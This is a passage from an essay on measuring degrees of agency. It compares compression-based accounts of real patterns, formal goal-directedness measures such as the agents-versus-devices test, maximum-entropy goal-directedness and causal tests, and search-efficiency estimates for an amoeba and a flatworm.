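where *L*(*H*) is the number of bits it takes to state the model, and *L*(*D* | *H*) is the number it takes to describe the data with the model's help. If the model gives the data a probability *P*(*D* | *H*), the second number is −log<sub>2</sub> *P*(*D* | *H*). Events that the model makes likely therefore cost few bits, and surprising ones cost many. Counting both parts penalises a model that fits perfectly only because it has memorised every detail.

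Suppose an animal makes 1,000 moves along a line, each one step left or right, while food switches sides at random. The animal moves toward the food 900 times and away from it 100 times. The sender and receiver both know where the food was at each step, so the sender only needs to transmit whether each move was toward it or away.

A code that treats every move as a coin flip needs one bit per move, or 1,000 bits. The goal model gives a move toward the food a probability of 0.9, so each of these moves costs about 0.152 bits and each move away costs about 3.322 bits:

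900 × 0.152 + 100 × 3.322 ≈ 469 bits

If stating the model takes another 50 bits, the total is 519 bits, and the goal model saves 481. Luck can't plausibly explain a saving this large, because if the moves were coin flips, a code chosen in advance would save that much with a probability of at most 1 in 2<sup>481</sup>.

This is evidence of a goal only if the food changes sides. If the food were always on the left, "it usually goes left" would give just as much compression without mentioning food.

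Suppose the observer sees only 20 moves, 18 of them toward the food. Encoding the moves with the goal model takes about 9 bits, but stating the model takes another 50, so the total is 59 bits against 20 for coin flips. The goal model starts to save bits only after about 94 moves. But the animal is the same after 20 moves as after 1,000, so its degree of agency should not have changed. The total saving is better understood as the strength of the evidence. The saving per move, which approaches 0.53 bits as the record gets longer, is a more plausible measure of degree.

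The comparison must include more than coin flips or a plain list, as a falling stone shows. Grünwald describes a table of the heights from which an object is dropped and the times it takes to land. A sender can use Newton's law to shorten the description of the table by stating the equation and then giving only the small differences between the predicted and measured times.

Suppose there are 100 drops and listing each time takes 10 bits, for a total of 1,000. Stating the law takes 60 bits and the leftover errors take 2 bits each, for a total of 260. Someone then adds that the stone wants to reach the ground as soon as possible. This wish doesn't predict the times unless the sender also states the law, so if the wish takes, say, 20 bits, the new description takes 280. That is 720 bits shorter than the list but 20 bits longer than the description without the wish. The stone therefore seems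 to have plenty of agency when the new description is compared with the list, but none when it is compared with the law.

### Stricter conditions for real patterns

Dennett's rule compares a description only with the full list, so it would count the stone's wish as part of a real pattern. In 2007, the philosophers James Ladyman and Don Ross proposed stricter conditions, which Suñé and Martínez explain in *Real patterns and indispensability*. A real pattern must be projectible, meaning that it supports predictions about cases not yet observed. It must also be non-redundant, meaning that a complete description of the data must include it.

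Suñé and Martínez show that Ladyman and Ross's definition doesn't enforce the second condition. They construct a dataset from two copies of a long random string. Part of that string is a real pattern, because it appears twice. But if someone adds a lot of irrelevant noise to this part, the padded version still meets the definition, because it carries information about the data and nothing shorter is enough to reproduce the data completely.

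The stone's wish is padding of the same kind. The law together with the wish carries information about the falling times, and no shorter statement reproduces all of them, errors included. Suñé and Martínez's replacement definition removes it. A pattern *Q* is dispensable if there is another pattern *P* such that

*K*(*D* | *P*, *Q*) = *K*(*D* | *P*) and *K*(*P*) < *K*(*Q*)

Here *K*(*P*) is the length of the shortest computer program that outputs *P*, and *K*(*D* | *P*) is the length of the shortest program that outputs *D* given *P* as input. If *P* is the law and *Q* is the law plus the wish, *Q* contains no more information about the data than *P* and takes longer to state, so the wish is dispensable.

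This result is good for the stone but awkward for the heat-seeking missile. The descriptions "it heads for the hottest thing in view" and "it turns toward the side of the sensor that receives more heat" carry nearly the same information about the missile's path. If they carry exactly the same information, the shorter one makes the other dispensable, and the missile's agency would depend on a difference of a few bits.

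McAllister (2026), in *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?*, doubts that any such condition can separate real patterns from bogus ones. Any dataset is the sum of any pattern we choose and the noise left over. How well a pattern compresses the data depends on this noise as well as on the pattern. McAllister imagines an experimenter who leaves the cause of a real pattern in place but rearranges the other causes until a bogus pattern compresses the new data better than the real one does. He concludes that if any pattern is real, all of them are.

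McAllister's conclusion is too strong. A bogus pattern can greatly compress a long record only if the record really contains that regularity, and in his story the experimenter has put it there by rearranging the other causes. The pattern then has a cause, so it is no longer bogus. But he is right that noise matters, and this is a serious problem for measuring degrees of agency.

Suppose that a strong wind pushes the animal around, so that only 600 of its 1,000 moves take it toward the food. The goal model now needs about 1,420 bits to describe the moves. If the observer lowers the model's probability of a move toward the food from 0.9 to 0.6, the best fit for these moves, it still needs 971 bits, plus 50 to state the model. The total of 1,021 is more than the 1,000 bits that the coin-flip model needs. The animal may be trying just as hard and have the same abilities, but its score has fallen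 to zero, because the score describes how the animal behaves in a particular setting. To learn about the animal itself, an observer would have to test it in several settings or include the wind in the model.

Ladyman, in *Patterns All The Way Up*, argues that scientists accept things as real when several independent measurements point to them. Some of the last people to doubt that atoms exist changed their minds when different methods gave the same count. In the flatworm experiments, biologists can identify a target from the voltage pattern as well as from the body that grows back. This makes the target less likely to be an artefact of one recording method, though a switch with two stable states would also explain both observations.

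### Changing the language

The 50 bits for stating the goal model were made up, and real cases have no obviously correct figure either. Grünwald warns that a model's description can be very long in one code and quite short in another, so the method is "in danger of becoming arbitrary". If observers can choose the code or programming language, they also seem able to choose how much agency a system has.

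The invariance theorem limits this freedom. It applies to general-purpose programming languages, which can all run the same computations. Let *K<sub>A</sub>*(*D*) be the length of the shortest program that prints the data in language *A*, and *K<sub>B</sub>*(*D*) the length in language *B*. Then there is a constant *c* such that, for all data,

|*K<sub>A</sub>*(*D*) − *K<sub>B</sub>*(*D*)| ≤ *c*

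This is because someone who has a short program in *A* can run it in *B* by first writing a translator for *A* in *B*. The translator may be long, but the same one works for 20 moves or a million, so its length doesn't depend on the data.

If the animal kept behaving the same way for a million moves, the goal model would save about 531,000 bits. A change of language that altered this by a few hundred bits would still leave the saving close to 0.53 bits per move. For long records and large savings, the theorem is therefore a good answer to the claim that the observer's language determines how much agency a system has.

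This answer is much weaker for short records. *Calculating Kolmogorov Complexity from the Output Frequency Distributions of Small Turing Machines* (2012) points out that the constant in the invariance theorem can be arbitrarily large, so it can greatly affect the complexity of short strings. *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity* (2008) describes a language built to make a plain row of zeros more complex than any other string of the same length. The theorem allows this language, although nobody would choose it for ordinary work.

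Sensible languages also give different description lengths. According to *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008), Kolmogorov, one of the theorem's discoverers, expected reasonable languages to agree to within hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands. Hundreds of bits are enough to matter here, because a change of language could make the goal model up to *c* bits longer and its rival up to *c* bits shorter, changing the gap between them by up to 2*c*. The gap in the 1,000-move example is 481 bits, so a constant of 241 could in principle reverse the result. The missile's two descriptions differ by a few bits at most, so almost any change of language could reverse that result.

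An observer could instead use a code that doesn't state the model's parameters separately. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) notes that two-part codes are usually not the most efficient and describes an alternative, the prequential code, which predicts each item from the ones before it. In the animal's case, the code could begin with even odds and, after *m* moves of which *a* were toward the food, assign a probability of (*a* + 1)/(*m* + 2) to the next move being toward it.

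This code needs about 474 bits for the 1,000 moves, close to the earlier 519. But it needs only about 12 bits for the 20 moves, so the goal model now gives a shorter code than coin flips for the short record, where its code was previously much longer. The new code uses no bits to state that distance from the food is what matters, because the sender and receiver agreed on that beforehand. Neither way of counting is a mistake, so with only 20 moves, whether the goal model counts as better depends on what the observer treats as already known.

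### Data, detail and computing time

The invariance theorem applies to descriptions of the same data, so it doesn't determine what an observer should record. Recording each move as "toward the food" or "away from it" made the goal easy to find. If the observer had recorded only the animal's temperature, a goal model might have had nothing to compress. If the record included every muscle contraction, the goal model might save the same few hundred bits out of millions. The observer's choice of system boundary can make a similar difference.

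Suñé and Martínez acknowledge a related problem. Anyone can make a random string count as a real pattern by creating a dataset that contains it twice. They reply that the data must come from actual empirical research, but they leave open exactly which datasets qualify.

Millhouse (2021) offers a way to limit such contrivances. He proposes that faithfully interpreting a physical system as having a certain pattern should need only a short program. A program that measures the distance between an animal and its food can be short, but Putnam's way of matching a rock to a computer would need a long list of labels for the rock's physical states. This criterion counts against tailored variables, but it doesn't help an observer choose between two natural sets of variables that both need short programs.

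Goal models also leave out most of the detail. Knowing that a woman wants coffee doesn't reveal the position of each of her fingers, let alone her atoms. *Compressibility and the Reality of Patterns* (2022) argues that the practice of data scientists complicates Dennett's idea that high-level models are compressed representations of a system's fine detail. Ladyman accepts that scientific patterns usually lose information. The gas laws describe a gas with three quantities instead of around 10<sup>23</sup>, and nobody can recover the states of the individual molecules from those three.

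An observer therefore has to decide which details matter, but some choices are better than others. Ladyman mentions the physicist James Clerk Maxwell, who treated a body as a particle when the distances between its parts didn't matter to the investigation. A planet can be treated as a particle for some purposes, but classical mechanics fails for electrons whatever the purpose. Similarly, an observer may choose to study where an animal goes and ignore how its muscles work, but can't choose whether its path follows the food.

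Computing time raises a deeper problem, as Dennett's own main example shows. The Game of Life is a grid of cells that are either on or off, and one short rule determines each cell's next state from its neighbours. In principle, a computer built inside the grid could play chess. Predicting its next move by asking what a good player would do is far easier than calculating the states of trillions of cells over hundreds of thousands of steps.

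But the easier description isn't shorter in the relevant sense. Given the starting grid, the rule describes everything that follows with perfect accuracy. Adding that the machine wants to checkmate its opponent saves the observer work but hardly any bits. The same is true for the Martians, who already know where all the particles are. If only the length of the description counts, and the observer has this much information, attributing goals to people adds nothing either.

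Ladyman and Ross's original definition partly deals with this. It uses logical depth, the number of steps a computer needs to produce the data from the shortest program, so it accounts for computation as well as length. Suñé and Martínez replaced depth with length because length is the more usual measure. For agency, depth has an important advantage, since most of the benefit of a goal model is the calculation it avoids.

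Anyone who counts work must also say how much work the observer can do and what the observer already knows. A defender of the continuum account can fix both in advance. It is then a fact that a goal model does best within those limits, just as a bridge will in fact hold a car but not a loaded lorry. Observers who used the same limits would agree on the result. The degree of agency would be a relation between the system and those limits, and a researcher could report it for a range of limits rather than as one number.

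No program can find the shortest description of every dataset, so even unlimited computing power wouldn't settle the matter. An observer who finds a goal model shorter than the full list of data has proved that a pattern exists. But in general nobody can prove that there is no shorter description without goals. Dennett's phrase about patterns that nobody has found therefore applies to these rival descriptions too. Agency scores are provisional, like other scientific findings, because a better mechanistic model could lower them.

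### When two patterns are equally good

Dennett allows that people may find different real patterns in the same data. He imagines two gamblers, Jones and Brown, who bet on the next item in a series. Jones uses a simple pattern that is often wrong. Brown has found some order in what Jones considers noise, so he makes fewer mistakes but works harder. Brown says his pattern is more real, and Jones replies that he is getting just as rich as Brown.

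The two-part code can settle some of these disputes. Suppose that Jones's pattern takes 50 bits to state and is wrong 10 per cent of the time, while Brown's takes 300 bits and is wrong 5 per cent of the time. After 1,000 items, the totals are about 519 bits for Jones and 586 for Brown. After 10,000, they are about 4,740 and 3,164. With enough data, Brown's more detailed pattern gives the shorter total. Jones may still have reason to use his own pattern because it is quick, but its speed is not evidence that it compresses the series better.

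More data doesn't always settle which of two interpretations is better. In another of Dennett's examples, Jones and Brown interpret the beliefs and desires of a woman named Ella. Their interpretations mostly agree but sometimes lead to opposite predictions, even about whether she will take her own life. Each has successes that the other lacks, and neither can use the other's successes to improve his own interpretation. Dennett thinks the two could remain equally good over the long run, with no deeper fact to show which describes Ella's real beliefs, so the choice between them would be "up to the observer".

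This is a smaller problem for degrees of agency than it sounds, because two interpretations that save the same number of bits give Ella the same degree of agency. A tie between a goal model and a model without goals, as with the missile, is harder to deal with. It may be an objective fact that the missile's path has a pattern, and even how many bits the pattern saves, but the bits don't determine whether the pattern is a goal.

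## Formal tests of whether a goal model fits best

To test whether a goal model fits a missile's path better than a goal-free model, researchers must first specify which models belong to each kind. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) did this in *Agents and Devices* for a simulated object moving around a grid, and calculated the probability that the object was an agent. AI researchers have since proposed several other measures. All of them turn the usefulness criterion, or something close to it, into a calculation and need inputs from an observer.

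### Agents and devices

Orseau and colleagues use the word "device" for a system described without goals. A device description states how the system responds to each input, such as "if the temperature is below the setting, start heating". An agent description is a goal model, from which the observer works out what the system will do. For a thermostat, the two descriptions are about equally simple, so Orseau and colleagues treat it as a borderline case. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game go, is a much clearer case of an agent. The network that chooses its moves is a long list of apparently arbitrary numbers, but the agent description, "it wants to win at go", is very short.

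The calculation uses a whole family of models of each kind. Each model gives a probability to the system's actions *y*, given its inputs *x*. The observer averages these probabilities over the family, using weights *w* (called priors) chosen before seeing the data:

*M*<sub>device</sub>(*y* | *x*) = Σ<sub>*d*</sub> *w<sub>d</sub>* *d*(*y* | *x*)

*M*<sub>agent</sub>(*y* | *x*) = Σ<sub>*u*</sub> *w<sub>u</sub>* π<sub>*u*</sub>(*y* | *x*)

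Here *d* is a device, and π<sub>*u*</sub> is the policy of an agent with utility function *u*. The agents are imperfect and sometimes take an action that isn't the best one. If the observer starts with even odds, Bayes' rule gives

*P*(agent | *x*, *y*) = *M*<sub>agent</sub> / (*M*<sub>agent</sub> + *M*<sub>device</sub>)

Each family must divide its weight among all its members, so it gains little from containing one complicated model that happens to fit. The weights penalize complexity, as the length of the model's description does in a two-part code.

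In the experiments, a triangle moves among walls and four coloured balloons. The agent family has four possible goals, one for each balloon. A device reacts only to its last move and to what is in the square ahead, which allows more than 10<sup>14</sup> devices. The table gives the negative natural logarithm of the probability that each family assigned to a path, so lower numbers mean a better fit.

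| Path | Devices | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Turning whenever it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Going straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Reaching the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Heading for one balloon, then for another | 64.5 | 92.1, or 30.3 if agents can switch goals |
| Moving at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

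The difference for the magenta balloon is 6.9, which means odds of more than 900 to 1 that the triangle is an agent. The clumsy route to the blue balloon also counts as agency, because that balloon is hard to reach by accident.

Some of these verdicts depend heavily on which models the observer included. Orseau and colleagues remark that someone might be tempted to say the wall-following triangle wants to avoid walls, but that it seems to lose its agency once we have the simple rule. However, avoiding walls was not among the four goals, so the calculation never tested that description. For the random path, the method gives a 92 per cent probability of a device, but the devices only fit less badly than the goal models. Rolling a four-sided die for each move would score about 138.6, which is better than either family.

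The path with two destinations is the most striking case. If agents have to keep one goal, the odds are about a trillion to one that the triangle is a device, but if they can switch goals, the odds are hundreds of trillions to one that it is an agent.

Orseau and colleagues call their definition relative because the result depends on the observer's background knowledge and computing power. If an observer has unlimited computing power and weights each program by its length alone, the device family includes programs that plan. The agent family can then never beat it by more than the length of a planner's description, much as in Armstrong and Mindermann's argument. The observer could penalise slow programs as well, but then everything may look like an agent, because the time agent models spend planning is not penalised. Orseau and colleagues suggest doubling the penalty for stating a goal to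 compensate. This is a sensible correction, but the triangle's path doesn't determine whether the penalty should be doubled or tripled.

The result is also the probability that the triangle is an agent, not its degree of agency. It approaches certainty as the record gets longer, even if the triangle's behaviour stays the same.

### Maximum-entropy goal-directedness

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) wanted to score goal-directedness by degree. Rajcic and Søgaard criticise the paper's predictive definition of goal-directedness.

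A goal by itself does not predict how competently a system will pursue it. MacDermott and colleagues therefore consider every level of success a system could have. For each level they take the most random policy that achieves it, which has the maximum entropy, so that they assume as little else as possible. For a single decision, this policy gives each action a probability proportional to e<sup>β*V*</sup>, where *V* is the action's expected utility. When β is zero, the choice is random, and as β rises, the better actions become more likely. The score for a policy π and a utility function *U* is

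MEG<sub>*U*</sub>(π) = max<sub>β</sub> *E*<sub>π</sub> [ Σ<sub>*D*</sub> ( ln π<sub>β</sub>(*D*) − ln(1/*n<sub>D</sub>*) ) ]

The sum covers all the system's decisions *D*, each with *n<sub>D</sub>* options. The first logarithm measures how well the goal model predicts the action, and the second measures how well random guessing predicts it. *E*<sub>π</sub> is the average over what happens when the system follows its own policy.

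Suppose a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and goes toward it 80 per cent of the time. The best goal model assigns a probability of 0.8 to that move, and the average natural logarithm of the probabilities it gives to the mouse's actual moves is −0.50. The average for a coin flip is −0.69, so the mouse scores the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options. An animal that moves toward its food 90 per cent of the time scores about 0.37, which is its saving of 0.53 bits per move in different units.

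Random behaviour scores zero because the best model of it has β = 0 and makes the same predictions as the baseline. The score is never negative, since that model is always available. A system also scores zero for any goal it can't affect. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese scores 0.69, because β can be negative. MacDermott and colleagues note that users could add a minus sign to such a mouse's score.

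If nobody knows the goal, the observer chooses a class of utility functions, scores the system against each one, and takes the highest score. Rescaling a utility function doesn't change the score, so the mouse needs only three: wanting cheese, wanting to avoid it, and not caring.

MacDermott and colleagues tested both versions in CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid with a goal in one corner and a cliff along the top row. Wind sometimes pushes the simulated agent an extra square toward the cliff. In one experiment, they mixed random moves into the agent's policy. With 10 per cent random moves, the policy scored 2.4 when they used the game's own reward and 26.1 when a neural network searched for the best-fitting utility function. With 50 per cent, the scores were 0.2 and 2.9, and with 90 per cent both were below 0.1. The scores fell as the moves became more random, as they should, but scores for the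 same policy could differ by a factor of ten, depending on which goals the observer allowed.

In the other experiment, the policies were always optimal, but the goal grew from one square to four. The score for the known goal fell from 37.8 to 21.4 and 16.8, then rose slightly to 18.9. Many policies reach a large goal, so reaching it is weaker evidence that the agent was trying to reach it. The unknown-goal score stayed between 32 and 36 because the agent always went to the nearest goal squares, so its behaviour also fitted a narrower goal.

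This makes sense if the score measures evidence, which is how MacDermott and colleagues say we should read it. It makes less sense if the score measures agency, because a commuter who will take any seat on the train is no less an agent than one who insists on a window seat.

The larger problem is that the formula compares the goal model only with a coin flip. Suppose an observer treats "stay" and "move" as a rock's two options each second, and its position as the target. A rock that stays put for ten seconds then scores 6.9, the highest possible score. If the baseline were a family of devices instead, it would include the rule "always stay", which predicts the rock just as well as the goal model does. The observer could deny that the rock has the option of moving, but the formula doesn't determine what a system's options are.

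The choice of target also matters, because Shah's recipe gives every deterministic policy the maximum score if the targets include the system's own actions. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by measuring goals about other things, such as the agent's location. They add that scoring a language model on the text it produces would reveal little.

### A causal test

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) had already proposed a different way to exclude rocks, by defining agents as systems that would change their policy if their actions affected the world differently. A rock may be the right size to block a pipe, but it would not adapt if the pipe were wider.

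The test requires experiments. For example, a mouse on ice chooses to go left or right but slips the other way a quarter of the time. The cheese is usually on the right. An experimenter moves it to the left for many trials, so that the mouse can learn. If the mouse starts going left, its choice depends on where the cheese is. The experimenter then makes the choice have no effect. If the mouse stops adapting to the cheese's location, it had been adapting for the sake of the choice's effects.

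The experimenter can also distinguish goals from means by stopping the mouse's position from affecting whether it gets cheese. A mouse that only wants cheese will then stop responding to changes in the ice. The experimenter can't make this distinction with maximum-entropy goal-directedness. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system can affect a target only through some earlier outcome, it scores at least as high for the earlier outcome as for the target.

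Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure correctly identifies decisions and goals under certain assumptions, including that agents always respond optimally. It can fail when the assumptions don't hold. For example, it treats a person and a robot with the same goal as one agent.

A thermostat by itself fails the test because it would keep turning the heater on in a cold room even if someone had rewired the heater to cool the room. But the designers would have built a different thermostat if they had known about the rewiring, so the thermostat counts as an agent together with the process that created it. Kenton and colleagues say the same about most programs trained by trial and error, because the training process adapts but the finished program generally doesn't. AlphaGo's move-choosing network would therefore usually not count as an agent by itself, although it is one of the best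 examples of an agent for Orseau and colleagues.

The causal test is a better guide to what a system is responding to than a good fit to one record. But to pass it, a system must be able to learn new effects, which is more than steering toward a goal requires. Insects that lay their eggs on shiny car bonnets would probably fail, even if they are good at finding water everywhere else.

MacDermott and colleagues object that the test gives only a yes or a no. They also point out that it depends on labelling some variables as "mechanisms", the rules that govern how other variables behave. The same mouse counts as an agent in a model with these variables but not in an equivalent model without them. But they accept that their own score might change in new conditions, and suggest also applying it to altered environments.

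### Ability, belief and random behaviour

An animal in a strong wind may score zero even if it is trying as hard as ever. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, address this by separating what a system can do from how fully it uses its abilities:

GD = (*R* − *R*<sub>0</sub>) / (*R*<sub>max</sub> − *R*<sub>0</sub>)

*R* is the system's average performance, *R*<sub>0</sub> is the performance of random choices, and *R*<sub>max</sub> is the best that a system with the same abilities could do. A score of 1 means the system makes full use of its abilities.

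Everitt and colleagues asked language models to build a tall tower from two simulated blocks. The models could take any number of noisy measurements of each block. The researchers first tested how accurately each model estimated a block's height when that was its only task, and used the results to calculate *R*<sub>max</sub>. Most of the models, all from early 2025 or before, fell short of full goal-directedness on at least some tasks. They often took too few measurements when measuring was only one step in a larger task. Motivational prompts helped only somewhat.

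This correction is useful in the case of the wind. But a thermostat that does everything it can would also score 1, so we can't use the measure to determine whether a thermostat has less agency than a person.

Rajcic and Søgaard point out that different goals can predict the same behavior, even when we know a system's abilities. A mouse running toward cheese may want that piece, any piece, or just to stop being hungry. They also show that the calculations become very hard when two mice compete and each has to guess what the other will do. This is a serious practical limit, but a quantity can still be a fact even if it is hard to calculate.

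They also tried to find goals inside systems. They trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained another program to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The program did no better than chance, and they concluded that networks don't encode goals directly. This is weak evidence, because someone could probably tell the networks apart by running them on examples from both tasks. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) both tests behaviour in altered environments and examines the model's internal representations.

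A more basic criticism concerns the system's beliefs about its environment. MacDermott and colleagues fix the environment and vary only the goal. In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024) let the observer choose the beliefs too. They prove that every system then has some combination of goal and beliefs under which it acts perfectly, though the combination may be trivial, such as any goal with the belief that nothing the system does matters. Every deterministic system, but no other, also has a combination under which its actual behaviour is the only perfect behaviour. In *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), they question whether behaviour can distinguish agents from non-agents even in principle.

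This is a strong argument against sorting systems by whether a goal model exists. It is much weaker against a continuum account, which compares how well goal models and their rivals predict. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) proposes checking whether a system's internal states change as a rational agent's beliefs would, rather than comparing predictions.

McGregor and colleagues also give a reason to doubt that random behaviour should always score zero. In a well-known puzzle, an absent-minded driver needs to take the second of two identical exits but can't remember whether he has passed the first. If he always turns off, he takes the wrong exit, and if he never does, he misses both. His best strategy is to turn off at random. If he does so with probability one half, his maximum-entropy goal-directedness is zero, even though he is following the best strategy available.

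Varied behaviour creates a similar difficulty. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* describes artificial agents that seek out as wide a range of actions and situations as possible. They can perform as well as agents that maximise a reward while behaving much more diversely, and the article suggests that this flexibility gives them more agency. But a model with a single fixed reward would predict their behaviour less well than that of the reward maximisers, and so would give them a lower score for agency.

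### What the observer supplies

The main measures need different inputs and reach very different verdicts on a working thermostat.

| Measure | Inputs from the observer | Baseline | Verdict on a thermostat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orseau and colleagues | Inputs and actions to record, candidate goals, device models, priors | The device models | Close to a tie |
| MacDermott and colleagues | Decisions and options, targets, candidate utility functions, environment | Random choice | Highest possible score |
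| Kenton and colleagues | Variables, which of them are mechanisms, changes to test, whether to include the system's makers | None | Not an agent without its makers |
| Everitt and colleagues | Task, scoring rule, relevant abilities | Random choice | 1, if it does all it can |

Once these inputs are fixed, the probability that Orseau and colleagues calculate is a fact about a given record, and anyone who calculates it correctly will get the same answer. Maximum-entropy goal-directedness is also a fact about a policy in a given environment. For a known goal, the calculation has a single maximum that a computer can approximate as closely as needed. For an unknown goal, the neural network may miss the best utility function, so its result is a lower bound. In CliffWorld with one goal square, the search found an average of 34.3, lower than the 37.8 obtained with the game's own reward.

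The result of the causal test is a fact about what the system would do, as long as the observer has also settled how the system can learn about each change. The score from Everitt and colleagues is less secure because they have to estimate the system's abilities from other tasks. A score above 1 would show that their estimate was too low.

Researchers have not settled on any of these definitions. *Math for AI safety* (2026) accepts that agency comes in degrees but treats goals and beliefs as not yet precisely defined. For now, it points to an AI system's time horizon, the difficulty of the tasks it completes about half the time. This measure tracks agency without defining a goal, but only for systems that can attempt the tasks.

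The data can help choose some of the inputs. The agent family fitted the motion of the triangle that changed direction far better when agents could switch goals, even though the calculation penalizes the extra flexibility. An observer could include both kinds of agent and use Bayes' rule to choose between them. But no amount of data can settle whether the engineer's rule for the heat-seeking missile belongs in the device family or the agent family.

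## Search efficiency as a measure of intelligence

Chis-Ciure and Levin propose measuring how much more efficiently a system reaches its goal than random search would. Their measure doesn't require anyone to sort descriptions into those with goals and those without, and they hope that having a number will resolve the stalled dispute with sceptics such as Adams and Figdor. They say it measures intelligence, which they define, following William James, as reaching a fixed goal by variable means. This definition is close to persistence and plasticity, so the measure might also be used to grade agency.

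### Problem spaces and K

In 1972, the AI pioneers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon described human problem-solving as a search through a space of possibilities. Chis-Ciure and Levin extend the idea to cells and tissues. A bicycle lock with four wheels of ten digits can illustrate the five parts of their problem space.

The states are the 10,000 settings of the wheels. The operators are the moves between states, here turning a wheel, and each move takes time or energy. The constraints list the moves that are physically impossible. The evaluation scores the states, and for a lock the only scores are open and shut. The horizon is the number of steps ahead the system takes into account.

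Search efficiency, *K*, compares two average costs:

*K* = log<sub>10</sub>(τ<sub>blind</sub> / τ<sub>agent</sub>)

Here τ<sub>blind</sub> is the effort a random walk through the space takes to reach a goal state, and τ<sub>agent</sub> is the effort the system itself takes. If we count each code tried as one unit, somebody guessing at random needs 10,000 tries on average and the owner needs one, so the owner's *K* is 4. A *K* of zero means the system does no better than chance, and a negative *K* means it does worse. A burglar who can feel a click when each wheel reaches the right digit needs at most 40 tries, for a *K* of at least 2.4, though much of that efficiency is due to the lock's clicks.

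Chis-Ciure and Levin chose chance as the baseline because it doesn't favour people, brains or any other kind of system. They say *K* corrects for the difficulty of the task, since a larger space makes both the blind search and the system's own search take more effort. They expect critics to reply that organisms obviously outperform blind search, and they answer that *K* turns this truism into something researchers can calculate, compare and refute.

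### The amoeba

*Dictyostelium discoideum* is a soil amoeba that crawls toward higher concentrations of a chemical called cyclic AMP. Chis-Ciure and Levin consider a cell that has to travel 100 micrometres, or about ten times its own length. A cell crawling at random spreads out at a rate *D* of 30 to 40 square micrometres per minute, and they estimate the time it needs to cover a distance *L* as

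τ<sub>blind</sub> ≈ *L*<sup>2</sup> / *D*

This comes to between 250 and 333 minutes, or 15,000 to 20,000 seconds. They estimate that a cell following the chemical takes about 100 seconds, so *K* is about 2.2 to 2.3.

Some versions of the formula divide by 2*D*, which halves the blind time. Chis-Ciure and Levin note that this lowers *K* by only 0.3, to about 1.9 or 2.0. The figure of 100 seconds matters more, because it requires the cell to crawl 60 micrometres per minute. *The physics of eukaryotic chemotaxis* (Levine and Rappel, 2013), one of the two sources cited for that figure, gives a speed of about 10 micrometres per minute. At that speed the trip takes 600 seconds and *K* is about 1.4 or 1.5. The rate of random crawling is also uncertain. *Hypoxia triggers collective aerotactic migration in Dictyostelium discoideum* (Cochet-Escartin, Demircigil and colleagues, 2021) reports 19 square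 micrometres per minute in ordinary air and 40 at 0.4 per cent oxygen. None of these corrections brings the amoeba's performance close to chance.

But it is less clear that *K* measures how good the amoeba is at finding its way. If the cell heads for its target at speed *v*, it takes *L*/*v*, and the formula becomes

*K* = log<sub>10</sub>(*vL* / *D*)

A cell that follows the chemical ten times as far therefore gains one point of *K* without following it any better. The correction for difficulty fails here because blind time grows with the square of the distance, while directed time grows only in proportion to the distance. Lack of oxygen also makes the cells wander about twice as widely, which by itself lowers their *K* by 0.3, even if they follow the chemical just as well as before.

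### The flatworm in barium

The flatworm *Dugesia japonica* loses its head in barium chloride, which blocks the channels that carry potassium in and out of cells. It then grows a new head that tolerates barium. In an earlier experiment by Levin's group, this took 37 days, and the levels of about 2,700 gene transcripts had changed in the new heads.

Chis-Ciure and Levin suppose that the worm had to change just ten of these together. There are about 5.6 × 10<sup>27</sup> ways to choose ten out of 2,700. They let about 100,000 stem cells search in parallel, each trying a new combination every 30 hours, when it divides. Trying every combination once would take 5.6 × 10<sup>22</sup> rounds, or about 6 × 10<sup>27</sup> seconds. The worm took 3.2 × 10<sup>6</sup> seconds, so

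*K* ≈ log<sub>10</sub>(6 × 10<sup>27</sup> / 3.2 × 10<sup>6</sup>) ≈ 21

They call this baseline very conservative because it leaves out all the genes that the worm didn't change. But it also greatly favors the worm, because it assumes that blind search must sample the whole space. That is reasonable only if about one combination works, since by their own definition a blind search ends when it reaches any goal state.

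If a million combinations worked, *K* would fall by 6. But if one combination in a million worked, blind search would need only about a million tries. The stem cells would make those tries in ten rounds, or about 12 days, which is faster than the worm. The table shows that the other assumptions also matter a great deal.

| Assumption | *K* |
|---|---|
| Ten of 2,700 genes, one combination works | 21 |
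| Ten of 2,700 genes, a million combinations work | 15 |
| Ten of 2,700 genes, one combination in a million works | −0.5 |
| Five of 2,700 genes, one combination works | 9 |
| Twenty of 2,700 genes, one combination works | 44 |
| Ten of 132 genes, one combination works | 8 |

The figure of 132 comes from *Transcriptional Profiling of Planarian Regeneration Habituating to Physiological Stressor* (Kapsetaki, Landsberger and Levin, 2026), which tested worms one at a time instead of pooling them. The 132 genes are those whose activity differed between barium-treated worms and intact ones. Of these, 42 had also changed in worms that had regrown from tail pieces without any barium. Kapsetaki and colleagues note that the earlier study did not control for the effects of regrowth. The two counts aren't strictly comparable, because the earlier study used heads and the new one used whole worms, but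 a drop from 21 to 8 means that the published *K* could be too high by a factor of ten trillion.

Nobody knows how many combinations work. Kapsetaki and colleagues found that ten of their twelve barium-treated worms had settled into one pattern of gene activity and the other two perhaps into a second. They take this as evidence against there being many solutions that each worm could find for itself. But worms with the same inherited machinery would settle into the same pattern however many patterns worked. The result is better evidence that the worms don't search blindly, because blind searchers would settle into different patterns if many worked.

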